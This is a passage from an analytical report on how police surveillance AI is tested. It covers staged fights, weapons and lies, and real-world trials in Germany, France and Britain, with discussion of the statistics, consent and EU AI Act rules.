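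Making false matches seem more common could lead operators to dismiss more correct alerts. False alarms stayed rare in the experiment with the letters, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. A force could compare these two options by giving some deployments planted alerts and others a second operator. Both groups would need enough planted alerts to count the errors.

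## Staged events in tests of behaviour, weapon and intent detection

Facial recognition is easier to test realistically than other surveillance software. When a recruit stands in for a wanted man, the software has to recognise him by his own face, just as it would a real fugitive. To test software that detects fights, falls or lies, testers have to ask people to act, and the acted event may be a poor copy of the real one.

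*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. It differs from external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. If police stage a fight on the square where they will use the software, with the same cameras and in the same light, the result should hold for that place, but it may still only show how well the software detects acted fights.

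How closely a staged event must resemble a real one depends on what the software measures. Software that detects entry to a closed area only needs the position of a body relative to a line, so an actor can produce the real event by stepping over the line. Software that claims to detect lies relies on signs of fear or mental effort, which may be absent when someone lies on request.

### Scenes from a script

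An early trial of behaviour detection took place at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where German police had already tried out facial recognition. The federal government announced in Deutscher Bundestag (2018) that a second pilot project there would test video analysis of various dangers. The software was meant to report people who entered closed areas or behaved conspicuously, count people on the platform and detect when a crowd scattered. In 2019 extras acted out such scenes at the station. Conspicuous behaviour is harder to stage than entry to a closed area, because the scriptwriter has to decide what counts as conspicuous, and the test then measures how well the software agrees with that decision.

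A later university project used the station's cameras to look for vandalism. HWR Berlin (2024) describes 27 staged sequences of 30 seconds each, in which people scribbled on surfaces with markers or put up stickers. The sequences covered three places, three times of day and three courses of action. Each combination occurred only once, so a miss could be due to chance.

The footage adds up to 13.5 minutes, which is too little to measure false alerts. *Abschlussbericht* (Hartenstein, 2025), the project's final report, gives the aim as detecting vandalism, especially by graffiti sprayers, and lists using the more than 100 existing cameras among the challenges. If the software raised one false alert per camera per day, staff would have to deal with more than 100 a day, but 13.5 minutes of video would have less than a 1% chance of containing one.

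Research datasets provide staged footage in large quantities. For MEVA, which Corona and colleagues published in 2021, about 100 actors spent three weeks at a closed training site in front of 38 cameras. This produced more than 9,300 hours of video, and the team labelled 144 of those hours for 37 types of activity. Most of these are everyday actions such as getting into a car or talking on a phone. They transfer well to real settings because an actor told to get into a car really does so. But a good score on them is weak evidence that the same software can recognise an assault.

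### Mannheim's staged fights

Police in Mannheim, Germany, have staged violence since 2020 to test software developed by the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute. The software first works out the position of a person's body and limbs, which Fraunhofer IOSB's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy* calls a digital skeleton, and then classifies the behaviour. A staged fight is therefore a good substitute for a real one if the actors' limbs move as they would in a real fight. This is doubtful, because officers hold back when they kick a colleague, and the colleague knows from the script when the blow is coming.

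The Mannheim project filmed 136 scripted scenes because hardly any public footage of real incidents exists to train the software on, according to the state's interior ministry in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the number had reached 2,000 by August 2026 and that the police want 10,000. Kurz doubts that police officers, who are not stuntmen, can imitate the dynamics of a real brawl.

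Staging more scenes will not show whether the software detects real fights as well as staged ones. If it catches 80% of staged fights but only 60% of real ones, a test on 136 staged scenes would measure the 80% with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. A test on 10,000 scenes would cut that error to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too high for real fights. The gap may be larger if the same officers act in both the training and test scenes, since the software could learn how those officers fight.

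Staged scenes are easier to justify for training than for testing. If acted fights teach the software to recognise real ones, it doesn't matter how artificial they were. Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a video, may need few staged scenes for training because they have already learned from large amounts of general footage. Testers would still need footage of real fights to measure how many such a model misses.

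#### What the control room already knows

Mannheim has a source of real events because officers in the control room watch the same cameras. In the first ten months of 2023 they noticed 552 incidents relevant to the police, and officers intervened at once in 334 of them, including 185 suspected crimes. The software was running at the same time, so the project could have counted how many of those incidents it also flagged.

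Ecologists use the same trick to count fish. If operators notice *H* incidents, the software correctly flags *S*, and *B* appear on both lists, then:

total incidents ≈ *H* × *S* / *B*

software's detection rate ≈ *B* / *H*

If the software had flagged 60% of the 185 suspected crimes, the standard error would have been 3.6 points, about the same as in a test on 136 staged scenes. Only some of those crimes would have involved movements that the software looks for, so the actual standard error would be larger. The estimated detection rate would be too high if operators and software both tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents. Operators would also have to list suspected crimes without seeing the alerts.

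In the same 2023 reply, the ministry called the system's results very reliable and robust, but also said that nobody could evaluate the alerts in detail because staff did not log them in a standard form. It promised a full evaluation, involving scientists, for early 2027. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025) gives the ministry's count of 40 cameras connected to the software, and Kurz puts the number at 59 in 2026. The police did not tell her how many alerts there had been in 2025 or which 17 patterns of behaviour triggered them. Schwarzbeck visited the monitored squares for *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (2025) and concluded that the technology works badly.

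The only public figure for errors is a daily rate "in the lower double digits". Kurz takes this to mean that 10% or 20% of alerts are false, which would be a good result. If the police instead meant 15 false alerts a day, that would be about 5,500 a year. Operators noticed 686 incidents in 2022, so even if the software had caught all of them, only 11% of its alerts would have been correct.

#### The same software in Hamburg

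Hamburg's police then tested whether the models trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere. They connected the software, without retraining it, to four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. This is a better test than more staged scenes, because the people on the square were not following a script.

In three months the software identified eleven incidents relevant to the police, according to a German news agency report carried in Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*. In one, someone apparently kicked another person in the head, and nobody had called the police even though the square was busy. This shows that the software, trained partly on acted violence, can recognise at least some real violence.

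Human operators might also have found about eleven incidents. Mannheim's operators noticed 552 in ten months on roughly 68 cameras, or about ten for four cameras over three months. The comparison is crude, because the squares differ and Mannheim's operators also counted drunk people and medical emergencies. A bigger problem is that the agency's report gives neither the number of false alerts nor the number of incidents the software missed. Hamburg nevertheless treated the added value as established and decided on a two-year follow-up.

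Schwarzbeck's *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026) reports that permanent automated monitoring began in October 2026 at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction in Berlin, with 30 cameras. One of his photographs shows a man who sleeps on a mattress there, and Schwarzbeck writes that the software must register him whenever he lies down. An extra lying on the ground to imitate a collapse would look much the same on camera.

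### What France found in real stations and streets

France has published the most detailed results from real use. A law of May 2023 allowed police, transport operators and towns to analyse surveillance video automatically at large events before, during and after the 2024 Olympics. The software looked for eight kinds of event. The official Comité d'évaluation reported on its performance in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The main figures come from the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the Paris police.

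| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entry to a closed area | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
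| Walking or driving the wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software did best on events that depend only on where people are, but it still made mistakes. From some camera angles, a passenger standing on the platform seemed to be on the track, and at one Olympic site, branches moving in the wind set off alerts. Staff could reduce such errors by redrawing the zone.

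The software was much worse at detecting abandoned objects. Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts for them during the Olympics, and puddles, reflections or light caused 35. The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage. Even the 102 correct alerts were mostly useless, because 81 were for cleaning equipment.

Fall detection performed so badly that the Paris police dropped it before the operational phase, because the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size. In Cannes, software from a different supplier once identified the pavement as a person. It also could not distinguish people who had fallen from those who had chosen to sit or lie down. Staged falls would not have revealed this last problem, because everyone on the ground would have been playing a casualty.

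#### Correct alerts that nobody needs

The committee separates technical errors, in which the event did not occur, from alerts that match the software's settings but are of no interest. RATP's software correctly reported 1,222 entries to closed areas during the Olympics, but only 11 mattered operationally. Many of the rest were probably by staff doing their jobs.

This is a second problem of construct validity. The software detects whether somebody has crossed a line, but the operator wants to know whether that person is in danger or has bad intentions. A staged intrusion hides this difference because the tester has already decided that the person should not be there. The numbers were also low because exceptionally many police and security staff were on duty that summer, and they had often already dealt with an incident.

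#### Where staging would have helped

The committee had plenty of data on false alerts but almost none on misses. To find misses, people would have had to watch all the video and compare what they saw with the software's alerts, which the operators rarely did. SNCF checked its control room's incident reports, but none concerned an event that the software was supposed to detect on the relevant cameras and dates. When crowding caused trouble at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect it had a suitable view.

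The committee had wanted staff to test the software on site by leaving objects, simulating the start of a fire or walking into closed areas. A check at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic rowing venue, came close to such a test. The software had spotted two police patrols in the detection zone, and the committee asked whether there had been others. There had not, so the software had detected both. With sixty deliberate intrusions, the committee could have measured a detection rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points.

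The committee also found that results in real use differed from those in the laboratory tests done before the contract. For example, staff had adjusted the cameras in fine weather and had to switch some off when it rained heavily at the start of the Games. Staging events at the real site avoids this problem if the tests include bad weather and night.

### Weapons

A weapon is easier to stage than a fight because a recruit can carry a real one, though the way they carry it is still acted. During the Cannes film festival, weapon detection software missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body, and it raised false alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses. A test in which volunteers hold pistols in plain view would not have revealed the missed guns, and a test without a crowd would probably not have revealed the false alerts.

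The software did better at the Cannes Christmas market, after the town switched to lower cameras and adjusted the settings. It now detected soldiers' rifles and toy guns. Only one alert in all the town's trials sent officers to check, and it was for a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall. The software had correctly detected something that looked like a weapon, but there was no threat.

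Walk-through scanners look for hidden weapons with sensors instead of cameras. In 2022 the BBC reported on a private test of a scanner made by the US company Evolv, in which testers walked through with large knives 24 times and the scanner missed the knife ten times (42%). With so few walks, the true miss rate could be from about 24% to 61%, but the test was enough to rule out reliable detection of such knives at the settings used.

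New York tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for a month in the summer of 2024. The police department reported 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alerts and found 12 knives and no guns. False alerts occurred on 4.3% of scans, and 9% of alerts were correct if every knife counts as a correct alert. At that false alert rate, scanning three million passengers a day would produce about 129,000 false alerts a day.

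The pilot could not show how well the scanners detect guns, the main concern, because nobody knows how many passengers carried one. As in seeded trials of facial recognition, testers would have to carry guns through to count how many the scanners miss, while false alerts can be counted among ordinary passengers carrying items such as laptops and umbrellas.

Politicians may see only successful demonstrations. At a hearing recorded in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026), the Christian Democrat Burkard Dregger recalled one in Stuttgart in which a man ran through a crowd with a machete and officers, guided by AI, disarmed him within 60 seconds. The ministry had said in December 2023 that Stuttgart had only conventional video surveillance, so either the system came later or people spotted the man without it. One success does not show how many knives such a system would miss.

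### Lies on request

The EU paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included software to detect lying travellers. An animated border guard asked questions through a webcam, and the software looked for signs of deceit in small facial movements. In an early test, 32 people played honest or lying travellers, and the software was correct about three-quarters of the time.

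With only about 16 people in each role, the standard error of each rate is around 11 percentage points. Even if the 75% accuracy held up, it would be of little use at a border. If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, the software would flag 75 liars and almost 25,000 honest people out of every 100,000 travellers.

The acting is a more basic problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. The experimenters told participants whether to lie, so they knew who was lying, which is hard to know at a real border. But the liars had not chosen to lie and had no reason to fear being caught. People who choose to lie to a border guard may have practised, or may do it because they lie well. Honest participants in a role play also have less reason to be nervous than honest travellers whose entry depends on a machine.

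#### The polygraph precedent

Researchers had already argued over these questions for decades about the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner questions the subject. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), after the government extended polygraph screening of staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

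Most of the experiments used mock crimes. An experimenter tells some volunteers to steal something, such as money from a desk, and tells others to do nothing. An examiner then tests them all. The review measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 across seven datasets from real investigations. The review concluded that such tests beat chance by a wide margin but fall well short of perfection.

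To show what this would mean for screening, the review assumed an accuracy of 0.90 and imagined testing 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies:

| How the examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| To protect the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in about 20 |

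Neither setting is attractive. The first puts about 1,600 loyal employees under suspicion, and the second lets most of the spies through.

The review also argued that the real accuracy of screening is almost certainly lower than these experiments suggest. In a mock-crime test, the examiner asks about one act that definitely happened, and both examiner and volunteer know what the questions refer to. A screening examiner does not know whether anything has happened and has to ask about categories of misconduct, such as mishandling secrets. An honest employee may remember a minor lapse and react to the question, while a spy may not regard what they did as covered by it.

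A volunteer risks losing at most a small reward, whereas an innocent employee can lose a career. Fear of a false accusation can produce the same bodily reactions as guilt. Spies also have a strong reason to learn countermeasures, such as biting the tongue during comparison questions, and a foreign service may train them to use these.

Defenders of the polygraph can argue that higher stakes should also make guilty people react more strongly, so mock crimes would understate accuracy. Results from real investigations seem to support them, since they were at least as good as those from the laboratory. But many of these field studies relied on confessions to establish who was guilty, and suspects are more likely to confess after failing the test. Guilty people who passed therefore tend to be missing from the data, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The studies also concerned specific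 crimes, so they provide little evidence about screening.

A second reply is that screening works without being accurate, because it deters spies and prompts people to admit things. The review accepted that this could happen, but a machine that people merely believed in could have the same effects. This argument is about effectiveness, and role plays provide no evidence for or against it.

iBorderCtrl was in a weaker position than the polygraph. It had one small role play where the polygraph had dozens of mock-crime experiments, and border control is a form of screening. Even the theory is less secure, since it is unclear that lying produces any movement of the face that other strain or embarrassment does not.

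### Which staged events transfer

The useful distinction is between what a staged event reproduces and what it leaves out:

| Staged event | What is real | What is missing | How far the detection rate transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a closed area | The person's position | The motive, which the software does not measure | Well, at the same site |
| Abandoned bag | The bag and the absence of its owner | Little that a camera could see | Well, at the same site |
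| Weapon | The object | The carrier's efforts to hide it | Fairly well, if testers try many ways of carrying it |
| Fall | The final posture | The loss of control | Poorly for the fall, better for a body on the ground |
| Fight | Rough movements of the limbs | Force, surprise and the reactions of bystanders | Unknown without real fights to compare |
| Lie | The false words | The choice to lie and the fear of consequences | Hardly at all |

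An abandoned bag is near the top of the table despite the poor results in France, which concern false alerts rather than missed bags. A bag that a tester leaves on a platform is an abandoned bag, so the share that the software detects is a fair estimate of its detection rate. The 78% of false alerts came from benches, buckets and puddles, which a staged test would include only if it took place in a working station.

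Staging is therefore most useful when the event is simple and rare, and testers can repeat it where the system will be used. Staged fights can reveal a bad system, since software that misses a slow, well-lit, unobstructed punch is unlikely to catch a real one. But showing that a system is good takes months of real incidents, with operators keeping their own list of them.

France may soon have reason to run the simpler kind of test, because an amendment proposed by Socialist members of the Assemblée nationale would limit automated analysis at the 2030 Winter Games to abandoned luggage and fires. The software performed poorly on both in 2024, but staff could stage both safely by leaving suitcases in stations and lighting small controlled fires at closed venues. A few weeks of ordinary video from the same cameras could then be used to measure how often the software raises false alerts.

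## Missing ground truth, consent and law in street trials

Police can avoid relying on recruits' acting by testing software on the public, which includes real wanted people who have not been told to keep their heads up. This is the better way to count false alerts, but it cannot replace a trial with recruits, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past undetected.

### Ways to count the misses

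The usual remedy for missing ground truth is to seed the crowd with volunteers. This assumes that the volunteers behave in front of the camera as wanted people do, and that their reference photographs are no better than those of wanted people.

In **silent running**, the software compares faces with the watchlist and logs its alerts, but officers do not act on them. Staff review the alerts afterwards. This gives a false alert rate without any wrongful stops, but it assumes that reviewers can recognise a false match from pictures alone, since no officer asks the person's name.

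Police can find the misses in a silent run only if they have a second record of who was there. Officers sometimes arrest wanted people near the cameras without the software's help, and staff could check the footage to see whether the software had flagged them. This would test the software on real fugitives and real police photographs. It would overstate accuracy if the people officers find on their own are easier for software to recognise than the rest, and a force might need months to collect fifty cases.

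**Manual annotation** means that people watch a sample of the footage and label who is in it. If one passer-by in 4,000 is wanted, reviewers would have to check about 400,000 faces to find 100 wanted people. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) needed about 12 seconds per picture to check a face against a single name. At that pace the job would take about 1,300 hours, and street reviewers would have to compare each face with a whole watchlist rather than one name.

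One way to save work is to replay the footage at a lower threshold and check only the extra candidates, as Essex Police did in Southend. This assumes that the people the software missed scored just below the original threshold. A face the software never found has no score, so the replay gives at best an upper limit on the detection rate.

**Estimation without labels** is the newest remedy. Knott and colleagues searched the web for pictures of named celebrities and Olympic athletes, and the results mixed the right person with other people. Five commercial cloud services, including Amazon Rekognition and Tencent, then scored the similarity of every pair of pictures found under the same name. Pictures of the same person mostly score high against each other, so they form a block in a table of the scores. The table's main eigenvector has one number per picture, near 1 for pictures inside the block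 and near 0 for the rest. The method repeats this for each service, and a majority vote decides which pictures show the named person. Those decisions serve as the ground truth for measuring each service's errors.

To check the method, one of the researchers also labelled about 60,000 faces by hand, which took 200 hours. The automatic labels agreed with the manual ones on about 99.5% of the pictures of celebrities and 97.8% of those of athletes. Both sets of labels ranked the services in the same order and showed the same large differences between groups, although the automatic method slightly underestimated the error rates.

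The method assumes that the software is accurate enough to separate matching and non-matching pairs clearly, and that there are many pictures of each person. Neither is true of a fugitive who passes a street camera once with his head down. Knott and colleagues tested one-to-one matching, not watchlist searches, and advise against using the method on very low-resolution images or masked faces. The method also hides misses common to most of the services. If three of the five fail to recognise a picture, the vote removes it from that person's set, and it no longer counts as a miss for any service. A police force could use the method to screen products before buying one, but not to estimate how many wanted people its cameras miss.

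### London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice

Police in Europe tried both volunteers and real suspects between 2016 and 2020. The software has changed a great deal since, but the designs are still instructive. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, compare four of these trials:

| Trial | Who was on the watchlist | What police measured | What the trial could not show |
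|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–19, ten deployments | Real suspects and other people of interest | Alerts, stops and arrests | How many wanted people the system missed |
| South Wales, 2017–20, 69 deployments | Real suspects and a vague range of others | Alerts and "overall utility" | Misses, or any effect on crime |
| Berlin, 2017–18, one station for a year | 312 volunteers, later 201 | Detection and false alerts | Whether officers would find wanted people |
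| Nice, February 2019, three days at a carnival entrance | Eight volunteers | Recognition in staged scenarios | A usable error rate |

In London the watchlist grew from 42 people to 2,401 over the trials, and the sites changed too. Most of the nine arrests came after the list had grown, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much the longer list contributed. Evaluators disagreed about the result. NPL, commissioned by the police, called the technology a valuable tool, while University of Essex researchers, who found only eight of 42 matches correct, criticised how the police had run the trials.

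South Wales Police put pictures from social media on some watchlists, which reportedly hurt performance badly. The Cardiff University evaluators could not measure the effect of picture quality from the deployments, so they ran a separate controlled trial. Both British forces also had many more officers standing by than on an ordinary shift, so the number of people they stopped after an alert is a poor guide to routine use.

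The Nice trial had ground truth but only eight volunteers. One wore a disguise and another supplied a 40-year-old photograph, both sensible tests. But even recognising all eight would have been weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a system with a true detection rate of 69% would do so about one time in twenty. A local company supplied the software free of charge, and the city's report declared the trial a success.

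Yeung and Li rightly conclude that only the trials with volunteers could measure both kinds of error. However, they relied on English-language sources and got some details wrong. They write that the second phase in Berlin tested detection of suspicious behaviour, but both phases tested face recognition. They also write that NPL's 2023 report left out misses, but it gives detection rates for every group.

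### What the Berlin figures measured

Any adult who regularly used Berlin's Südkreuz station could volunteer for the facial recognition test. The year's testing cost about €261,000, excluding staff, according to the government's answers to MPs in the Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018). About €73,000 of this went on the reference system, which used transponders carried by volunteers to record when they were in the test area. Volunteers received €25 vouchers, and those who passed through most often could win an Apple Watch.

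This design was better than NPL's in one respect, because the volunteers were commuters going about their business in every season, and the police told them only to behave naturally, and only if they asked. But the volunteers knew about the test, and MPs from the Left Party asked whether they might look into the cameras more often than other travellers. The government replied in the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018) that it had no reason to expect different results in real use, but it offered no evidence. The campaign group Endstation objected in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the police had not tested people who try to hide their faces, although these were the people the police hoped to find.

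Three products, from AnyVision, Herta Security and Idemia, processed the same video. In the first six months the watchlist held good photographs of the volunteers. In the second it held stills from the station's own surveillance cameras, to imitate the poor pictures that police often have of suspects. The police also combined the three products, and much of the later dispute was about which figures described which arrangement:

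| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, single system | 68.5% | not stated |
| First phase, three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second phase, alert if any system finds a match | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second phase, alert only if all three agree | about two-thirds | 0.00018% |
| Interior ministry's headline | 80% | 0.1% |

The headline figures in DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) don't match any other row. Police checked about two million passages in the second phase and found 6,760 false alerts from the three systems together, or 0.34% of passages. This averages 0.11% per system, so the headline figures probably describe the average single system in the second phase.

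The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the police of deliberately embellishing the results, and Endstation called the combination of three poor systems a conjuring trick. Combining the systems is legitimate as long as both error rates come from the same arrangement. Requiring all three to agree cut false alerts about 1,900-fold compared with letting any one raise the alarm, because different products rarely mistake the same passer-by for the same volunteer. With the 26,000 people the test cameras captured each day, that would mean one false alert every three weeks instead of nearly 90 a day. The federal police leaned towards accepting an alert from any one system because that finds more people.

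The three systems' misses overlapped much more than their false matches did. Staff found 567 misses among the 6,835 transponder records they checked in the second phase. If these are the passages that no system recognised, all three failed on about 8%. If each system had missed 20% of passages independently of the others, all three would have failed on only 0.8%. With that much overlap, a vote among products would not reliably estimate detection on a street.

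Some of the numbers are still inconsistent. In the first phase, 4,397 false alerts among about 930,000 passages make 0.47%, not 0.67%. Yeung and Li put the true success rate between 12% and 65.8%, which excludes the 68.5% that the MPs cited as the average for a single system. Someone seems to have swapped the last two digits, in which case 68.5% may be the best system's rate and the average was lower.

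The second phase's better rate of over 80% is probably too high for pictures of suspects, which usually come from a shop or a phone. The trial used stills from the station's own cameras, which share their angle and lighting with the live video from the same place, and this helps the software. The government answered that the stills could have come from other stations with similar cameras, but they did not.

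None of this predicts how current software would perform. The average Berlin system, using a list of 201 volunteers, wrongly flagged about one person in 900. NPL estimates that Corsight's software wrongly flags one in 57,000 with a list nine times as long.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Yeung and Li argue that anyone who tests AI on the public has three duties. The *epistemic* duty is to produce sound knowledge, which requires a stated purpose, methods suited to it, and criteria for success set in advance. The *ethical* duty is to protect people from harm, normally with participants' informed consent. The *legal* duty is to respect the rights of everyone the test affects, including people who don't know it is happening.

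They also separate *functional performance* from *operational effectiveness*, which police often mix and which correspond to accuracy and effectiveness. Volunteers suit tests of functional performance, while real suspects suit tests of operational effectiveness. In London the stated aim was to find wanted people, but the police also said the cameras deterred crime and reassured the public, without measuring either effect. When the cameras went up at a shopping centre in Stratford, local officers said that homeless people were behind much of the crime that concerned them, yet few homeless people went to the centre.

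The German interior ministry's test was meant to establish whether the systems added significant value to police work, but the ministry had not said how much value would be enough. Asked whether detection above 70% and false alerts below 1% counted as success, it replied in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2018) that success did not depend solely on recognition rates. It judged that the systems did add significant value, and without a threshold no result could have contradicted that judgment.

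A police force can use an early trial to learn which camera position or threshold works, then fix the settings and the pass mark and run a fresh trial. This meets the reasonable objection a force may raise, that it cannot set criteria for a technology it has never used and that a rigid plan would prevent it from learning. The force could decide, for example, to buy the system only if it detects at least 80% of seeded volunteers and raises fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passages in every ethnic group. The exploratory trial can suggest those numbers, but it cannot also prove that the system meets them.

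### Who agreed to take part

Instructed participants can consent because testers recruit them one by one, but the quality of their consent depends on the information they receive. In Berlin, data protection activists claimed within weeks that the transponders recorded more than volunteers had been told, as The Local's *Facial recognition cameras at Berlin station are tricking volunteers, activists claim* (2017) reports. The ministry denied deceiving anyone. The federal data protection commissioner, who had approved the trial on condition that volunteers gave informed consent, agreed with the critics on this point and asked for a halt, according to DW's *Facial recognition divides German public* (2017).

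Consent is harder to get from passers-by, because a realistic trial needs a crowd and nobody can collect signatures from a crowd. At Südkreuz the cameras captured 26,000 people a day to test the recognition of a few hundred. Blue floor markings showed where face recognition was running, and white ones showed the way round it. The police spent about €72,000 on the markings, nearly as much as on the reference system. But walking over a blue marking is weak evidence of consent, since a commuter late for a train may not read it.

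Early in the London trials, people had no way to avoid the cameras. Some officers considered people who turned away suspicious, although a briefing had told them that turning round was not in itself a reason for suspicion. After a false alert, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black schoolboy and led him into a side street. He had not agreed to take part in a trial, and for him it was an ordinary police stop.

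A silent run avoids such stops but still scans the public. Seeding a crowd with volunteers also involves scanning the public, since the software has to process every face around the volunteers. Recording only the volunteers would solve this, but without a crowd the trial would lose the obstructed views and the chance to count false alerts at scale.

### Article 60 and its exceptions

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act now allows suppliers to test high-risk systems, which include most police uses of facial recognition, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The supplier must submit a testing plan to a national market surveillance authority, and the plan generally counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by another six, for a total of a year, the length of the Berlin trial. Participants must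 give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. Yeung and Li welcome the approval step, but point out that the Act leaves the European Commission to specify what a plan must contain. They want the three duties to guide the Commission.

In law enforcement trials, the supplier can test people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on them and the supplier deletes their personal data afterwards. Police trials also go into a non-public section of the EU's database.

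The condition about negative effects seems to exclude trials like London's, where alerts led to arrests. Such a trial would count as real use, and Article 60 does not override the Act's general ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. That ban has applied since February 2025. Its exceptions cover searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats such as terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes. They require a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation by a court or independent authority. A trial like Berlin's, which looked only for volunteers and led to no police action, would fit Article 60 much more easily. It is less clear whether the travellers around the volunteers would count as test subjects, because the Act defines a subject as someone who participates.

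Deleting the data protects passers-by but makes the results harder to check. MPs asked how many correct matches in Berlin concerned volunteers who had left their transponders at home. The government could not say, because it had not analysed this during the trial and had since deleted the personal data. NPL could test Corsight's software on its 2022 video only because someone had kept the footage, including the crowd. A European supplier relying on the exception might have to delete such footage after the first test, unless the plan defined later replays as part of that test.

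The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 60 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so suppliers may have to follow the rules on testing well before their products have to meet the Act's standards.

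Germany relied for the Berlin trial on the federal police's ordinary power to use video cameras, arguing that the test had no legal consequences for anyone. It promised a specific law before any regular use. The Bundestag interior committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) proposes adding real-time biometric detection to a bill to modernise the Federal Police Act.

#### Britain

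Britain has no counterpart to Article 60, and its law makes no special allowance for deployments that police call trials. Police rely on their common law powers to prevent crime, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. The main precedent comes from the South Wales trials, which the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that police had enough power under common law to use the technology, but ruled that the deployments were unlawful. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place cameras, and its data protection assessment was inadequate.

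The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The force could not simply accept the supplier's assurance that the training data were diverse. This gives British forces a legal reason to commission trials with volunteers of known ethnicity, since officers in a street trial can only guess the ethnicity of the people flagged and know nothing about those the system missed.

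## From correct alerts to arrests and less crime

Volunteers of known ethnicity can help a force meet that legal duty, but no trial with instructed participants can show whether the technology reduces crime. Recruits commit no offences, so there is no crime for the cameras to deter. Recruits who set off an alert repeat the route, so the trial can't measure any effect of real suspects going to prison, or of their seeing the van and moving to another street.

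The detection rate still matters because it limits how many people officers can arrest after an alert. If the system in Essex detected 89% of wanted passers-by instead of the 51% measured in Chelmsford, officers could stop up to three-quarters more wanted people. Whether crime would then fall depends on what happens after the alert.

### From alert to charge

Each step from an alert to less crime needs its own evidence:

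| Step | Evidence it needs | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert to stop | A log of each alert and what officers did | Essex: 118 stops from 145 alerts |
| Stop to arrest | The reason for each arrest | Essex: 44 arrests from 118 stops |
| Arrest to charge | Police and court records | London: over 1,000 people charged or cautioned from over 1,400 arrests |
| Charge to less crime | Crime counts with and without the system, on the same streets and nearby | None that settles the question |

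The Essex figures are totals for the 16 deployments on the Essex Police website. Of the 118 people stopped, officers arrested 44 and dealt with 49 in some other way, which leaves 25 stops with no recorded outcome. If the arrests led to charges or cautions as often as in London, the 145 alerts would have produced about 31 charges or cautions. A stop without an arrest can still be useful, for example when officers find a missing child or check that a sex offender is obeying a court order.

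An alert does not by itself give officers the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone, as Yeung and Li note in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. Officers may ask questions, but the person does not have to answer. Evaluators of the early London trials nevertheless saw a "presumption to intervene", so a high ratio of stops to alerts may partly reflect officers' habit of following the software.

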